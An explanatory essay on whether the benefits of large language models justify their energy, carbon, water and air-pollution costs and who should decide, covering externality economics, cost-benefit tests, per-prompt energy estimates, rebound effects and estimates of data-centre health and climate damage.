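# Whether the benefits of large language models justify their social and environmental costs, and who should decide

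## The question and the terms needed to follow it

A large language model is an AI system trained on vast amounts of text to predict and produce language. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on these models. People use them to answer questions, write computer code and, when the model works as an "agent", carry out whole tasks. ChatGPT alone had roughly a billion weekly users by June 2026, according to Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use* (2026), a guide from the research group Epoch AI. The models also require a lot of electricity, water and money, and some of the harm falls on people who never chose it, such as a family living downwind of a data centre's gas turbines.

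People who argue about whether large language models are worth their social and environmental costs are usually arguing about two questions at once. The question of balance is whether the benefits exceed the costs, counting everyone. The question of standing is whose judgement on that should prevail, that of the companies that make the models and the people who use them, or that of the public.

Whether the benefits of language models outweigh their costs is a separate question from who has the right to decide whether to accept those costs. A surgeon may be right that an operation would do a patient more good than harm, but the patient may still refuse it, and operating anyway would be wrong. The patient may also have every right to choose and still choose badly. Language models are a harder case than surgery because many people bear the costs. Some are keen users, others have never opened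 a chatbot, and none of them can consent for the rest. The two questions are still connected, because whoever weighs the benefits against the costs also decides which ones to count.

### Models and the places they run

Training is the stage at which a developer, the company that makes the model, sets the model's internal numbers. Software predicts the next fragment of a text, compares its prediction with the actual fragment, adjusts the numbers slightly and repeats. A recent training run for a leading model involves around 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, by Ostrovsky's figures. If everyone on Earth did one calculation a second, they would need about 400 million years to finish.

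Inference is running the finished model to answer a request. One reply takes some 100 trillion calculations, so a training run uses as much computation as about a trillion replies. A billion people sending one message a day would receive that many replies in under three years, and agents use far more computation per task than a chat does.

Training and inference happen in data centres, which are warehouses of specialised chips with their own power supply and cooling. The largest draw as much power as a small city and go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

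### Costs that prices leave out, and how economists add them up

An external cost is a cost of some activity that falls on people who are not party to it and that the price leaves out. Take an invented example. A data centre operator can run an extra gas turbine for $4 million a year and sell the additional computing for $5 million. The exhaust does $2 million of harm to people nearby. The operator sees a gain of $1 million and switches the turbine on, and the operator and neighbours taken together end up $1 million worse off. Helbling (2010), in *What Are Externalities?*, gives the general rule: where private costs are lower than social costs, firms produce too much. (There are external benefits as well. A company's research adds to knowledge that others use without paying, and then firms do too little of it.)

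Economists have two classic remedies. In 1920 Arthur Pigou suggested taxing polluters by the amount of harm they cause, and a $2 million tax would make the turbine unprofitable. Ronald Coase pointed out in 1960 that the parties might bargain instead. The neighbours could pay the operator $1.5 million to leave the turbine off, and both sides would be better off than if it ran. But bargaining needs clear property rights, easy negotiation and good information on both sides, and Helbling considers it unworkable for greenhouse gases, whose damage spreads over the whole world.

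A cost–benefit analysis converts all the gains and losses from a decision into one unit, usually money, and compares the totals. The Regulatory Review's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Social Welfare Functions* describes a version in which gains count at what the winners would pay for them and losses count at the smallest sum the losers would accept to put up with them. Suppose a turbine produces $1 million of gains, and its exhaust does $600,000 of harm, spread over 200 households at $3,000 each. The turbine passes because the total gain is larger than the total loss.

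The traditional justification for weighing the operator's gain against the households' loss is the Kaldor–Hicks test, named after two economists who published their versions in 1939. A change passes Kaldor's version if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they do. Here the operator could send each household $3,000 and keep $400,000. Hicks's version requires that the losers be unable to pay the winners in advance to give up the change. The turbine passes that too, because households facing a $600,000 loss would not pay the $1 million it would take to stop it.

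The test is appealing because a stricter rule, approving only changes that leave nobody worse off, gives no verdict on most public policy, since most policy hurts someone. But if the operator does pay, nobody loses and the stricter rule would have been enough. If the operator does not pay, the possibility of payment is "a meager consolation", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice*, which also points to a bias towards the rich, who can offer more for whatever they want. *Cost–Benefit Analysis*, a reference article on the philosophical issues, lists the idea that one person's gain can make up for another's loss among the method's contentious assumptions. It also leaves open whether justice belongs inside the sum or needs separate treatment.

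The 200 households might accept every figure in this calculation and still object that nobody asked them. That objection is about standing, so a more careful estimate of the exhaust would not resolve it.

### How the question arose

The modern debate more or less began with *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019), which estimated the electricity used and carbon dioxide emitted in training the language models of the day. (NLP is natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language.) The researchers ran each model for up to a day, sampled the processors' power draw, and multiplied the average by the training time the model's makers had reported, then by 1.58 to cover cooling and other overheads. For BERT, a Google model, the hardware drew about 12 kilowatts for 79 hours, which comes to 1,507 kilowatt-hours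 including overheads. At the US average of 0.954 pounds of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, that meant 1,438 pounds, somewhat less than their figure for one passenger's air travel between New York and San Francisco.

Their most striking number was 626,155 pounds of emissions, about five times what an average car emits over its lifetime, fuel included. That was the estimate for a neural architecture search, in which software tries out many possible designs for a model. An ordinary training run of the large Transformer, the kind of model the search built on, came to 192 pounds. The estimate for the search was also rougher than it looks, because Strubell and colleagues had no public figure for the power draw of Google's own AI chips, called TPUs. They instead calculated the emissions as if the search had run for 274,120 hours on eight graphics processors.

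The search improved the best score on a standard test of English-to-German translation by 0.1 points and cost at least $150,000 in computing time. Strubell and colleagues wanted researchers to compare costs and benefits like this routinely, so they asked authors to report training time and computing resources with every new model.

That request has largely gone unmet. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) examined Hugging Face, a public library of more than two million AI models and related files, and found that under 0.2 per cent of the models have any disclosed environmental footprint. *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025), which Strubell co-wrote, traces how best-effort estimates that were inaccurate or stripped of their context became misinformation while developers disclosed less and less.

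A less noticed result from 2019 has held up better. Strubell and colleagues examined the logs of one research project and found 4,789 training jobs over 172 days. The electricity cost about $5 for a single model and $9,870 for the whole project. Ostrovsky describes the same pattern at today's AI companies, which use many times as much computing on experiments and abandoned models as on the final training run, so counting only that run understates the total.

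In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) moved from measuring the costs of language models to asking whether those costs were justified. Models had been growing quickly, and the researchers asked how big is too big. They recommended "weighing the environmental and financial costs first", before a research team commits to a project. They also saw that a favourable total would not settle the question, because risks and benefits "do not accrue to the same people". They asked whether it was fair for people in the Maldives, which rising seas threaten, to bear the environmental harm from ever larger English models when nobody was building comparable ones for Dhivehi, the islanders' language.

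They also addressed an objection to their own position. Language models had helped to improve speech recognition, which produces automatic captions for deaf people, so backing away from larger models might hurt the very groups the paper meant to protect. They replied that the largest models were typically too slow for live captioning and that there were other ways to improve captions. If large models did turn out to be essential, they said, researchers should look for ways to keep that use while limiting the harmful ones.

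The reply depends on what models could do in 2021, which has changed enormously. Bender and colleagues regarded a language model as a system that stitches words together by probability without reference to meaning, which they called a "stochastic parrot", and so they rated its benefits low. A reader who thinks they misjudged the benefits can still accept the point about the Maldives, because it does not depend on how capable the models are.

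The paper was more cautious about standing. It called on researchers to consult the people whom a system would affect, including those affected only through other people's use of it. The decision itself stayed with the researchers or their employers. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper, led Google's ethical AI team. *What's in the Chatterbox?* (Okerlund, Klasky and colleagues, 2022) retells Gebru's account that Google tried to stop her from releasing the paper without major revisions and fired her when she refused.

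Some months before ChatGPT appeared, Okerlund and colleagues at the University of Michigan treated the spread of language models as a matter for public policy, like roads or medicines, rather than a decision for laboratories. They looked at what had happened with similar technologies in the past and used it to predict the effects of language models. For example, US highway planners in the 1960s displaced more than 30,000 Black and immigrant families a year, so they expected companies to put data centres where land was cheap and residents had little power. Some of their forecasts are now out of date, such as the prediction that scientists would try the models for translation, find the results full of errors and give up.

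Their report also describes a precedent. In 1964 several US government agencies set up a committee to judge whether machine translation from Russian was worth its cost. The committee found that human translation was better and, once editing was included, cheaper, and it recommended that defence agencies stop paying for machine translation. Federal funding largely stopped until the 1990s. A public body could make that judgement about a language technology because the public was paying for it. By 2022 a few large companies were funding language models themselves, and Okerlund and colleagues wanted regulation to provide the check that a public budget once had.

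The scale of training has grown enormously since these three works. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, roughly 200,000 times as much as the BERT run, and cost $490 million. Outsiders still have to guess at much of this, and their estimates differ. Epoch AI puts the resulting emissions at about 154,000 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent, while Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) gives 72,816 for the same model.

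### Four decisions

People decide whether to train a particular language model, whether to release it, whether to build a data centre, and whether to use a model for a given task, but nobody is in a position to decide whether the world should have language models. Each of these four decisions has different costs and different people with a claim to be heard.

The developer decides whether to train a model, and commits money and electricity before knowing how good it will be. Strubell and colleagues wrote about this decision, and Bender and colleagues mostly did too.

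Releasing a model adds little to the electricity already used, but it makes possible everything people later do with the model, good and bad. Okerlund and colleagues wanted a federal regulator to evaluate and approve models based on their accuracy, training data and security.

Unlike a model, a data centre has a fixed location, so its noise, exhaust and demands on the local grid affect identifiable neighbours. The Michigan group proposed environmental assessments for new data centres that would cover local utility prices, effects on marginalised communities, human rights in the mining of minerals, and the climate.

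A person or organisation with a task to do decides whether to use a model, and the stakes depend heavily on the task. Okerlund and colleagues proposed closer scrutiny for applications in criminal justice and patient care than for less consequential ones. The University of Ottawa's *The cost of intelligence*, a guide to the harms of generative AI, leaves the decision to its readers, who may refuse the tools, use them with restraint or press for stronger regulation. The guide compares this choice to withdrawing a drug that does some good but causes too many adverse reactions. The comparison fits the advice awkwardly, because governments regulate drugs rather than leaving the decision to each patient.

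A person can consistently answer these four questions differently. Someone may believe that xAI should never have trained Grok 4 and still see nothing wrong with using it to check a contract, since the electricity for training has already been used. But the decisions also affect one another. Developers train larger models and build more data centres because they expect customers, and each use adds a little evidence of demand. One person who gives up chatbots saves the energy of a few replies and barely changes that expectation, but a hospital system or a government that does so may change it much more.

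## Energy, carbon and water: from one prompt to the whole industry

In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), all Google employees, found that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant in May 2025 used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) of electricity. They compare this to the electricity a television uses in about nine seconds. The prompt also released 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent (the amount of carbon dioxide that would have the same warming effect as all the greenhouse gases released) and evaporated 0.26 millilitres of water, about five drops. These figures are tiny, but they depend heavily on what the team decided to include.

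### Electricity for one prompt

Chatbots run on specialised chips called accelerators, in computers that also contain ordinary processors and memory. Google's engineers recorded the power these computers drew while serving Gemini, added it up over a day or longer and divided by the number of prompts. The accelerators used 0.14 Wh per prompt, and the ordinary processors and memory used 0.06 Wh. Idle machines kept ready for surges in traffic used another 0.02 Wh, and cooling and power conversion in the building also used 0.02 Wh.

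Engineers measure the building's share with power usage effectiveness (PUE), the electricity entering a site divided by the electricity that reaches the computers. Google's average is 1.09, so a prompt that uses 0.22 Wh for computing needs 0.24 Wh in total. Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* uses 1.45 as the US average, and at that ratio the same prompt would need 0.32 Wh.

Elsworth and colleagues got 0.10 Wh per prompt when they counted only the accelerators, and only in the most efficient tenth of Google's data centres. An early test of an open model called BLOOM got 4 Wh, partly because the machine handled one request at a time, whereas a commercial service handles many at once on the same chips. *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* estimates 0.31 Wh for a typical query to a large, well-run model and finds that prominent public estimates were 4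 to 20 times too high. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave 0.34 Wh for an average ChatGPT prompt, without saying what that included. About 0.3 Wh is therefore a reasonable figure for an ordinary text prompt.

Google's figure of 0.24 Wh per prompt is a median that excludes training, the user's own device and the networks outside Google's control. Elsworth and colleagues ranked the models behind Gemini by average energy per prompt and reported the average for the model that handled the middle prompt. They chose the median because a few heavy prompts distort the mean. If 99 prompts use 0.24 Wh each and one starts a long job that uses 100 Wh, the median is still 0.24 Wh, but the mean is 1.24 Wh. The median is reasonable for describing a typical user, but it is a poor starting point for estimating Gemini's total energy use, because only the mean gives the right total when multiplied by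 the number of prompts.

### Three ways to count the carbon

Elsworth and colleagues estimated carbon emissions by multiplying the energy by an emission factor, the grams released per kilowatt-hour (kWh, or 1,000 Wh), and adding 0.010 grams for making the hardware and burning fuel on site. The choice of emission factor affects the result more than anything else in the calculation.

Location-based accounting uses the mix of power plants on the grids where the data centres are located. By this method, Google's emissions factor in 2024 was 345 grams per kWh. Market-based accounting credits a company for the clean electricity it buys, even when that electricity goes to someone else, and Google's purchases lowered its factor to 94 grams. The published figure of 0.03 grams per prompt is market-based. With the location-based factor, it would be 0.09 grams.

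There is a decent case for giving the credit, because a developer of wind or solar farms takes less risk when a buyer has promised to buy the output for years. Technology companies signed about 40 per cent of all corporate contracts for renewable power in 2025, according to *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that tracks energy supply and demand. The case against is that somebody might have built the wind farm anyway. In *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*, Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025) raise that objection to carbon offsets, where a company pays for emission cuts elsewhere, and add that offsets rarely help the people living near the pollution. Both points apply to power contracts too.

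Location-based and market-based factors are both averages, which can misrepresent the emissions an additional data centre causes. If a grid gets 60 per cent of its electricity from nuclear plants and dams, which emit almost nothing while running, and 40 per cent from gas plants that emit 500 grams per kWh, its average is 200 grams per kWh. But if the nuclear plants and dams are already running at full capacity, the gas plants have to burn more fuel when a data centre connects. The marginal emission factor, which measures the emissions from each additional kWh, is therefore 500 grams.

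A cost–benefit analysis compares the world with a decision to the world without it, so it needs the marginal emissions factor, which is the extra emissions caused by each extra unit of electricity used. Nobody can measure this directly. It changes by the hour, and over ten years new demand may also lead to new power plants, which could be wind farms or gas turbines.

The marginal factor is easiest to see where a data centre burns its own gas. Sustainable AI Group's dashboard uses an assumed 640 grams per kWh for that case. At that rate, a Gemini prompt would release about 0.16 grams, five times the published figure. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas generation to power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States, where developers do not want to wait for grid connections.

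### Water, and the making of the machines

Many data centres cool their computers by evaporating water because this uses less electricity than other methods. Google's data centres evaporate 1.15 litres for every kWh of computing, which works out to roughly a quarter of a millilitre per prompt. That figure includes only water that evaporates on site, about 80 per cent of what Google draws.

Google's figure leaves out the water evaporated by power plants that make steam. Assuming, for illustration, that the plants supplying Google lost 2 litres per kWh, each prompt would use another half a millilitre, nearly tripling the total. Water use also matters more in dry places. Google says its new data centres in areas of high water stress will normally use air cooling. This is likely to require more electricity.

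The French developer Mistral used a much wider boundary. Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) reports a life-cycle analysis, which follows a product from raw materials onwards, done with the consultancy Carbone 4 and the French environment agency ADEME. A reply of 400 tokens (fragments of text), or about 300 words, released 1.14 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent and consumed 45 millilitres of water. These are over 30 times Google's figure for carbon and about 170 times its figure for water.

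Part of the difference is accounting, since Mistral used location-based factors, and doing the same for Google narrows the carbon gap to about twelve times. Mistral also included the impacts of manufacturing servers, and some of its computing ran in regions with carbon-intensive electricity. Reply length and model size may explain more. Mistral found that impacts rise roughly in proportion to model size, but it published no energy figure, so outsiders can't work out how much each of these contributes.

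Mistral reports a total footprint for its model Mistral Large 2 of 20,400 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent and 281,000 cubic metres of water. Generating about 18 billion replies would emit the same amount of carbon. Mistral labels this total the footprint of training but dates it "after 18 months of usage", so some of it may come from running the model.

The manufacturing figures are the least reliable. Mistral had to approximate the impact of making its graphics processors because no reliable inventory exists. Luccioni and her co-authors note that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, publishes no detailed data on its suppliers or chemical processes, which rules out a full life-cycle analysis. In Google's figures, hardware and on-site fuel make up about 30 per cent of a prompt's emissions under market-based accounting but only about 11 per cent under location-based accounting,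 because hardware accounts for a larger share of the total when a company's electricity is counted as cleaner.

### What outsiders have had to estimate since

Google and Mistral published environmental disclosures in the summer of 2025, and later disclosures from the industry have added little. According to Heatmap News' *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026), no AI company had released figures comparing the energy use of its models as of September 2026, so users can't tell whether they are using an efficient model or an energy-intensive one.

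For an open model, which anyone can download and run, an outsider can at least estimate energy use from the hardware. In *What's the environmental impact of my AI usage?*, the software developer Wickham (2026) took a server with eight Nvidia chips drawing 1.4 kilowatts each, added 1.5 kilowatts for the rest of the machine, and adjusted the 12.7-kilowatt total for the building's overhead. The estimate excludes training and chip manufacture. To cover other companies' models, Wickham assumed that environmental impact rises in line with price.

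That assumption is shaky, because when Sustainable AI Group, a research and advisory company, compared models directly, the cheaper one used more energy in about one pair out of five. The company tested more than 20 open models over some 2,400 runs, matched each closed model to the open ones that performed most like it, and inferred the closed model's energy use from theirs. For the same task, the choice of model could change energy use more than 30-fold. These estimates are probably the best public guide to models such as Claude and GPT, but they are indirect. The Gemini estimates are less independent because they start from Google's disclosure. Boris Gamazaychikov, the company's chief executive, told Heatmap News that developers who think the numbers are wrong are welcome to prove it with data.

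| Source | Electricity | Carbon dioxide equivalent | Water | Includes | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsworth and colleagues: median Gemini text prompt | 0.24 Wh | 0.03 g (market-based) | 0.26 mL | Computers, idle machines, building overhead, making the hardware | Training, users' devices, outside networks, water at power plants |
| Mistral AI: 400-token reply | No figure | 1.14 g (location-based) | 45 mL | All electricity in serving the reply, making the servers | Users' devices; training appears separately |
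| Altman: average ChatGPT prompt | 0.34 Wh | No figure | 0.3 mL | Unknown | Unknown |
| Sustainable AI Group: estimates for closed models | Varies by model | 640 g per kWh by default | No figure yet | Computers, idle machines, overhead, making the hardware and the building | Training |

### Cheaper questions, heavier tasks

Energy use per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year, a rate the IEA calls unprecedented in energy history. Google reports that the median Gemini prompt used 33 times less energy in May 2025 than a year earlier. But Sustainable AI Group found no meaningful relationship between a leading model's release date and its energy use.

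Both findings can be true. A small model can now answer a question that needed a developer's best model two years ago, so the energy needed to answer that question falls very quickly. The best current model can still use as much energy as earlier best models did. Google's median is the energy used by the middle prompt, so it also falls when most users are moved to a smaller model.

People also give models much more demanding tasks than they used to. The IEA says that making a video, reasoning at length before answering or working as an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than simple text. Sustainable AI Group found a much smaller gap, with a typical agent session using 27 times as much energy as a typical chat session and a heavy one over 100 times as much. Much of the disagreement is about what to compare. *How much electricity does AI consume?*, by the environmental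 researcher Ritchie, reviews the IEA's benchmarks, which run from 0.05 Wh of chip energy for a medium text query to about 50 Wh for the most demanding agent tasks. That thousandfold range starts from a single query, whereas Sustainable AI Group starts from a chat session, which usually contains more than one medium query.

The additional energy doesn't always produce a better answer. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (Song, 2026) tested six open models on five software tasks and found that teams of agents used, on average, 6.36 times as much energy as a single query. The teams improved the detection of security flaws, but 59 of the 66 set-ups with the best trade-offs between accuracy, speed and energy used one agent or none.

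### Why a prompt is negligible and the industry is not

The IEA calculates that if every conventional web search in the world became a simple AI query, those queries would use less than 4 terawatt-hours (TWh, or trillion watt-hours) of electricity a year. That is under 1 per cent of the 485 TWh that the world's data centres used in 2025.

Ritchie assumes ten billion queries a day, similar to the number of Google searches, and a generous 1 Wh for each. These queries would use 3.65 TWh a year, about 2 per cent of the 155 TWh that data centres built specifically for AI used in 2025.

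Nobody outside the companies knows where the rest went. The 155 TWh figure is fairly solid, since the IEA calculates it from server shipments and the power those servers draw rather than by counting prompts. Ritchie considers training, but even very large runs use less than 1 TWh each, although the experiments and abandoned models behind them use a lot more. Video is another possibility. Ritchie's best guess is AI that people barely notice they are using, such as summaries in search results, social media feeds, advertising and translation, along with business software.

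Agents could also use a lot of electricity. Ritchie imagines someone who gives agents 24 demanding tasks a day at 100 Wh each, including overhead. That person would use 2.4 kWh a day, about as much as one tumble dryer cycle. Ten million people doing this every day would use nearly 9 TWh a year, more than twice as much as the ten billion daily questions.

So the claims that a chatbot question uses a trivial amount of electricity and that AI is a serious new load on the grid can both be right. Mistakes come from using one figure to calculate the other. Dividing the 155 TWh by ten billion daily questions gives 42 Wh per question, over 100 times what Google measured, because the total includes electricity used for videos and advertising. Multiplying Google's median by the number of questions misses nearly all of the industry's electricity.

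Data centres' electricity consumption rose 17 per cent in 2025, while global electricity demand rose 3 per cent. Consumption at AI-focused sites rose 50 per cent. In its 2026 report on energy and AI, the IEA projects that all data centres will use about 950 TWh in 2030, around 3 per cent of the world's electricity, with consumption at AI-focused sites tripling. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) reports that the agency warned again in November that consumption could double by 2030 and strain grids. Ritchie notes that the IEA's scenarios for 2030 differ by only about 100 TWh either way, because companies have already committed to much of the building and shortages limit how much more they can add. The scenarios diverge more after 2030.

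The IEA expects emissions from data centres to double to around 350 million tonnes in 2035, about 2 per cent of the global power sector's total. World totals are a poor guide to local effects, because data centres use about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity but 5 per cent in the United States, over 20 per cent in Ireland and more than a quarter in Virginia. Ritchie points out that microwaves and kettles would also strain the grid if a few places had to power all of them.

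### Does efficiency save energy?

If energy per task falls tenfold a year, total energy use can still rise because of the rebound effect, in which greater efficiency makes each use cheaper and so increases total use. Suppose a chatbot uses 100 gigawatt-hours a year and its owner halves the energy per reply. If people's behaviour didn't change, it would use 50. If cheaper replies lead people to request 40 per cent more of them, it uses 70, and the rebound cancels 20 of the 50 gigawatt-hours saved. If people request 150 per cent more, it uses 125, which is more than before the efficiency gain.

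An increase of that kind is called Jevons' paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had coincided with higher coal consumption. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) explains that a direct rebound requires both an efficiency gain and elastic demand, meaning that people buy noticeably more when the price falls. For the full paradox to occur, use must more than double whenever the energy per use halves.

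Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford argue that AI is prone to rebound effects, in which greater efficiency leads to more consumption. They note that chips and buildings have become more efficient, yet Nvidia shipped 3.7 million graphics processors in 2024, over a million more than the year before. They also describe indirect rebounds, such as people spending the money they save on other things and AI-targeted advertising persuading them to buy more.

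The chip sales are limited evidence of a rebound, because Nvidia would also have sold more processors if language models had simply become more useful. Measuring a rebound requires knowing how much people would have used AI without the efficiency gains, and nobody has observed that. The 2026 review *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* describes environmental research on AI's system-wide effects as limited and mostly conceptual.

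Luccioni and her co-authors also report a precedent that points the other way. During the dot-com boom, forecasters warned of runaway electricity use by computers, but it never came. Jonathan Koomey and Eric Masanet, who study the energy use of computing, later blamed bad data and a failure to allow for improvements in data centre efficiency. Luccioni and her co-authors reply that AI need not follow the same path, and the 50 per cent growth of 2025 supports them. But that growth doesn't show that efficiency increased total electricity use. One of the IEA's scenarios has lower electricity demand because efficiency improves faster, which makes sense only if the rebound cancels just part of the savings.

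Even a complete rebound isn't necessarily bad, and the blogger Masley, in *Jevons' Paradox*, questions the habit of treating it as purely negative. When cheaper computing lets more people use a model, they benefit, and a cost–benefit analysis has to include that benefit alongside the additional emissions. But the users get most of the benefit while the emissions affect everyone, so the rebound can still leave the world worse off if the price of a reply doesn't include the damage from emissions.

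## How pollution from data centres is turned into dollars

The price of a chatbot reply does not include the harm done by the power plants that supply the electricity. The most detailed US estimate, Muller's *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy* (2026), puts the damage from powering about 2,800 data centres in 2025 at $24.6 billion. Muller, an economist at Carnegie Mellon University, calls this total "gross external damages", the money value of harm from air pollution and greenhouse gases. It is "gross" because Muller does not subtract what companies paid to clean up their emissions or to buy pollution allowances.

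### From electricity to deaths

Muller began with commercial data on the power that each facility's computers use, and converted it to a year's electricity in megawatt-hours (MWh, or 1,000 kWh):

electricity = (kilowatts ÷ 1,000) × PUE × 8,760 × load factor

PUE is the ratio that accounts for cooling and other overheads, and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. The load factor is the fraction of a facility's capacity that is drawing power. Muller set it at 55 per cent, in the middle of the range suggested by S&P Global, which supplied the data. A hypothetical facility with 40 megawatts of computing capacity and a PUE of 1.4 would use 40 × 1.4 × 8,760 × 0.55, or about 270,000 MWh a year.

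To get from electricity to pollution, Muller took each regional grid, divided the total emissions of its power plants by all the electricity they generated, and multiplied the result by each data centre's consumption. Some of the emissions are fine particles, which are less than 2.5 micrometres across and penetrate deep into the lungs. Others are gases, such as sulphur dioxide, that form more of these particles in the air. A computer model called AP4 then estimates how much the concentration of fine particles rises in every county, and how many people die as a result:

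extra deaths = population × normal death rate × (1 − e<sup>−β × rise in particles</sup>)

β measures how steeply death rates rise with pollution, and Muller took its value from a long-running American Cancer Society study. Suppose that β is 0.006, that 9,000 people die each year in a county of a million, and that data centres add 0.02 micrograms of particles to each cubic metre of air. The part in brackets comes to about 0.00012, and multiplying it by 9,000 gives about one extra death a year, though nobody could say whose. The result depends on the assumption that a tiny increase in pollution, spread over many people, does proportionate harm.

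Muller counted only deaths, which make up most of the damage from air pollution. Adding illnesses could count the same person twice, once for an asthma emergency and again for an early death.

### Pricing a death and a tonne of carbon

The value of a statistical life converts those deaths into money. It is the total a group of people would pay for small reductions in risk that together prevent one expected death, not the amount one person would pay to escape certain death. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to cut their risk of dying this year by one in 100,000, the value would be $10 million. Economists estimate it from surveys and from the extra wages that dangerous jobs pay. Muller started with $10 million, formerly the preferred figure of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), adjusted it to 2025 dollars, and applied it to people of every age and income. If the value varied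 with what each person would pay, rich people's lives would count for more.

For carbon dioxide, Muller multiplied the tonnes emitted by the social cost of carbon, the estimated damage in today's money from emitting one more tonne. Much of that damage lies far in the future, so the estimate depends heavily on the discount rate, the annual percentage by which later losses count for less. A loss of $1,000 in 100 years counts as $138 today at 2 per cent and $52 at 3 per cent. Muller used a main figure of about $190 a tonne and an alternative of about $50, both from the Biden administration. They differ partly because the higher figure uses a discount rate of 2 per cent and the lower one 3 per cent.

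Muller's average for Virginia is $92 of damage per MWh. The hypothetical facility would cause about $25 million of damage a year there, roughly $20 million through greenhouse gases and $5 million through air pollution.

### What the $24.6 billion contains

Greenhouse gases account for $20 billion of the national total, or about 80 per cent. Air pollution accounts for the other $4.6 billion, which at Muller's value of a statistical life corresponds to between 400 and 450 deaths a year. The press article *Data centers are dealing hidden damage to environmental and public health* (Bove, 2026) described the whole total as the cost of premature deaths, which overstates the part due to air pollution about fivefold.

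Muller reran the calculation with different assumptions, changing one at a time:

| Assumption changed | Electricity | Greenhouse gases | Air pollution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 251 TWh | $20.0bn | $4.6bn | $24.6bn |
| Carbon at $50 a tonne | 251 TWh | $5.3bn | $4.6bn | $9.9bn |
| Load factor of 75 per cent | 343 TWh | $27.3bn | $6.3bn | $33.6bn |
| Deaths rise more steeply with pollution | 251 TWh | $20.0bn | $10.7bn | $30.7bn |

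The true figure could lie outside this range, because several assumptions could be wrong at once. Using both the higher load and the steeper death rate would give a total of about $42 billion.

The damage averages $101 per MWh across all the electricity, or about 10 cents per kWh. At that rate, the median Gemini prompt, which uses 0.24 Wh, causes about a four-hundredth of a cent of damage. But in six of the ten states with the most damage, the damage per MWh exceeds the price commercial customers pay for that electricity.

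AI's share of the damage is much less certain than the total. Bove reported that $3.7 billion was "directly tied" to AI, but Muller calculated that figure by taking 15 per cent of the total and called the calculation provisional. He based it on an estimate that AI accounts for about 15 per cent of data centres' energy use. According to the IEA's newer figures, AI-focused sites used nearly a third of the world's data centre electricity in 2025. The same share of Muller's total would be nearly $8 billion. Neither number separates language models from other AI. Muller's data also include 121 cryptocurrency mines, which do about $5.2 billion of damage, more than the paper assigns to AI.

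Data centres in Virginia cause $4.3 billion of the damage and those in Texas $3.2 billion, together about 30 per cent of the total. Some of this harm occurs outside the states where the data centres are. Climate damage is global, and polluted air drifts towards large populations, so the counties with the most damage from particle pollution contain big cities such as Houston and Dallas. If companies build everything they had planned as of late 2025, the national total could rise by up to 85 per cent.

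Muller also compared the damage with the economic output of the data processing and hosting industry. Nationally, the damage equals about 5 per cent of output. In North Dakota, data centres cause $665 million of damage while the industry produces $121 million of output, and in Wyoming the figures are $244 million and $114 million. These state ratios make data centres look worse than they should, because the output figures are from 2024, a year before the damage, and omit whatever customers in other states gain. California accounts for 37 per cent of the industry's output but only 2 per cent of the damage, which suggests that companies and their data centres are often in different states.

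### An earlier estimate of the health costs

In *The Unpaid Toll* (2024), Han, Wu and colleagues forecast that US data centres could impose health costs of more than $20 billion a year by 2030. They used COBRA, an EPA screening tool that follows much the same steps as AP4 but also counts asthma attacks, hospital visits and lost working days. They did not put a price on carbon emissions. The forecast included about 1,300 premature deaths a year, the midpoint of a range from 940 to 1,590, according to Caltech's *Air Pollution and the Public Health Costs of AI*.

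The $20 billion estimate depends on a forecast by the consultancy McKinsey that data centres would use 519 TWh in 2030, over twice Muller's figure for 2025. In a later revision, Han and colleagues used different forecasts, for 2028 instead of 2030, and now expect $20.9 billion if consumption reaches 580 TWh and $11.7 billion if it reaches 325 TWh. For 2023 they estimate $6.7 billion and 433 deaths, about 1.3 per cent of the health damage from all the fuel the United States burns outside vehicles.

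Both papers produced headline totals of $20 billion or more, mostly by coincidence. Muller's total is largely climate damage in 2025, while the forecast by Han and colleagues is entirely health damage in a future year with far more data centres. A fairer comparison counts only the damage from power plants' air pollution, per MWh of electricity used. That is about $35 for Han and colleagues in 2023 and $18 for Muller in 2025. The choice of β probably explains most of the difference. Han and colleagues report the midpoint between a shallow and a steep relationship between particles and deaths, whereas Muller's main result uses a shallow one. The midpoint of Muller's two results would be about $30.

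### What grid averages miss

Muller used each grid's average emissions rather than the marginal emissions that data centres add. Han and colleagues tried both for 2023 in their original paper and got $5.6 billion with average emissions and $7.6 billion with marginal ones. Using averages therefore probably understates the damage, but Muller also gave companies no credit for the clean power they buy, which may overstate it.

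A data centre with its own gas turbines may not benefit from the nuclear plants and wind farms on the regional grid. EESI, a US institute for energy and environmental policy, counts more than 90 gigawatts of off-grid gas plants that data centre developers are planning or building. Sustainable AI Group assumes that on-site gas emits 640 grams of carbon per kWh. At that rate and Muller's main carbon price, the carbon alone would do about $122 of damage per MWh, compared with about $80 for grid power.

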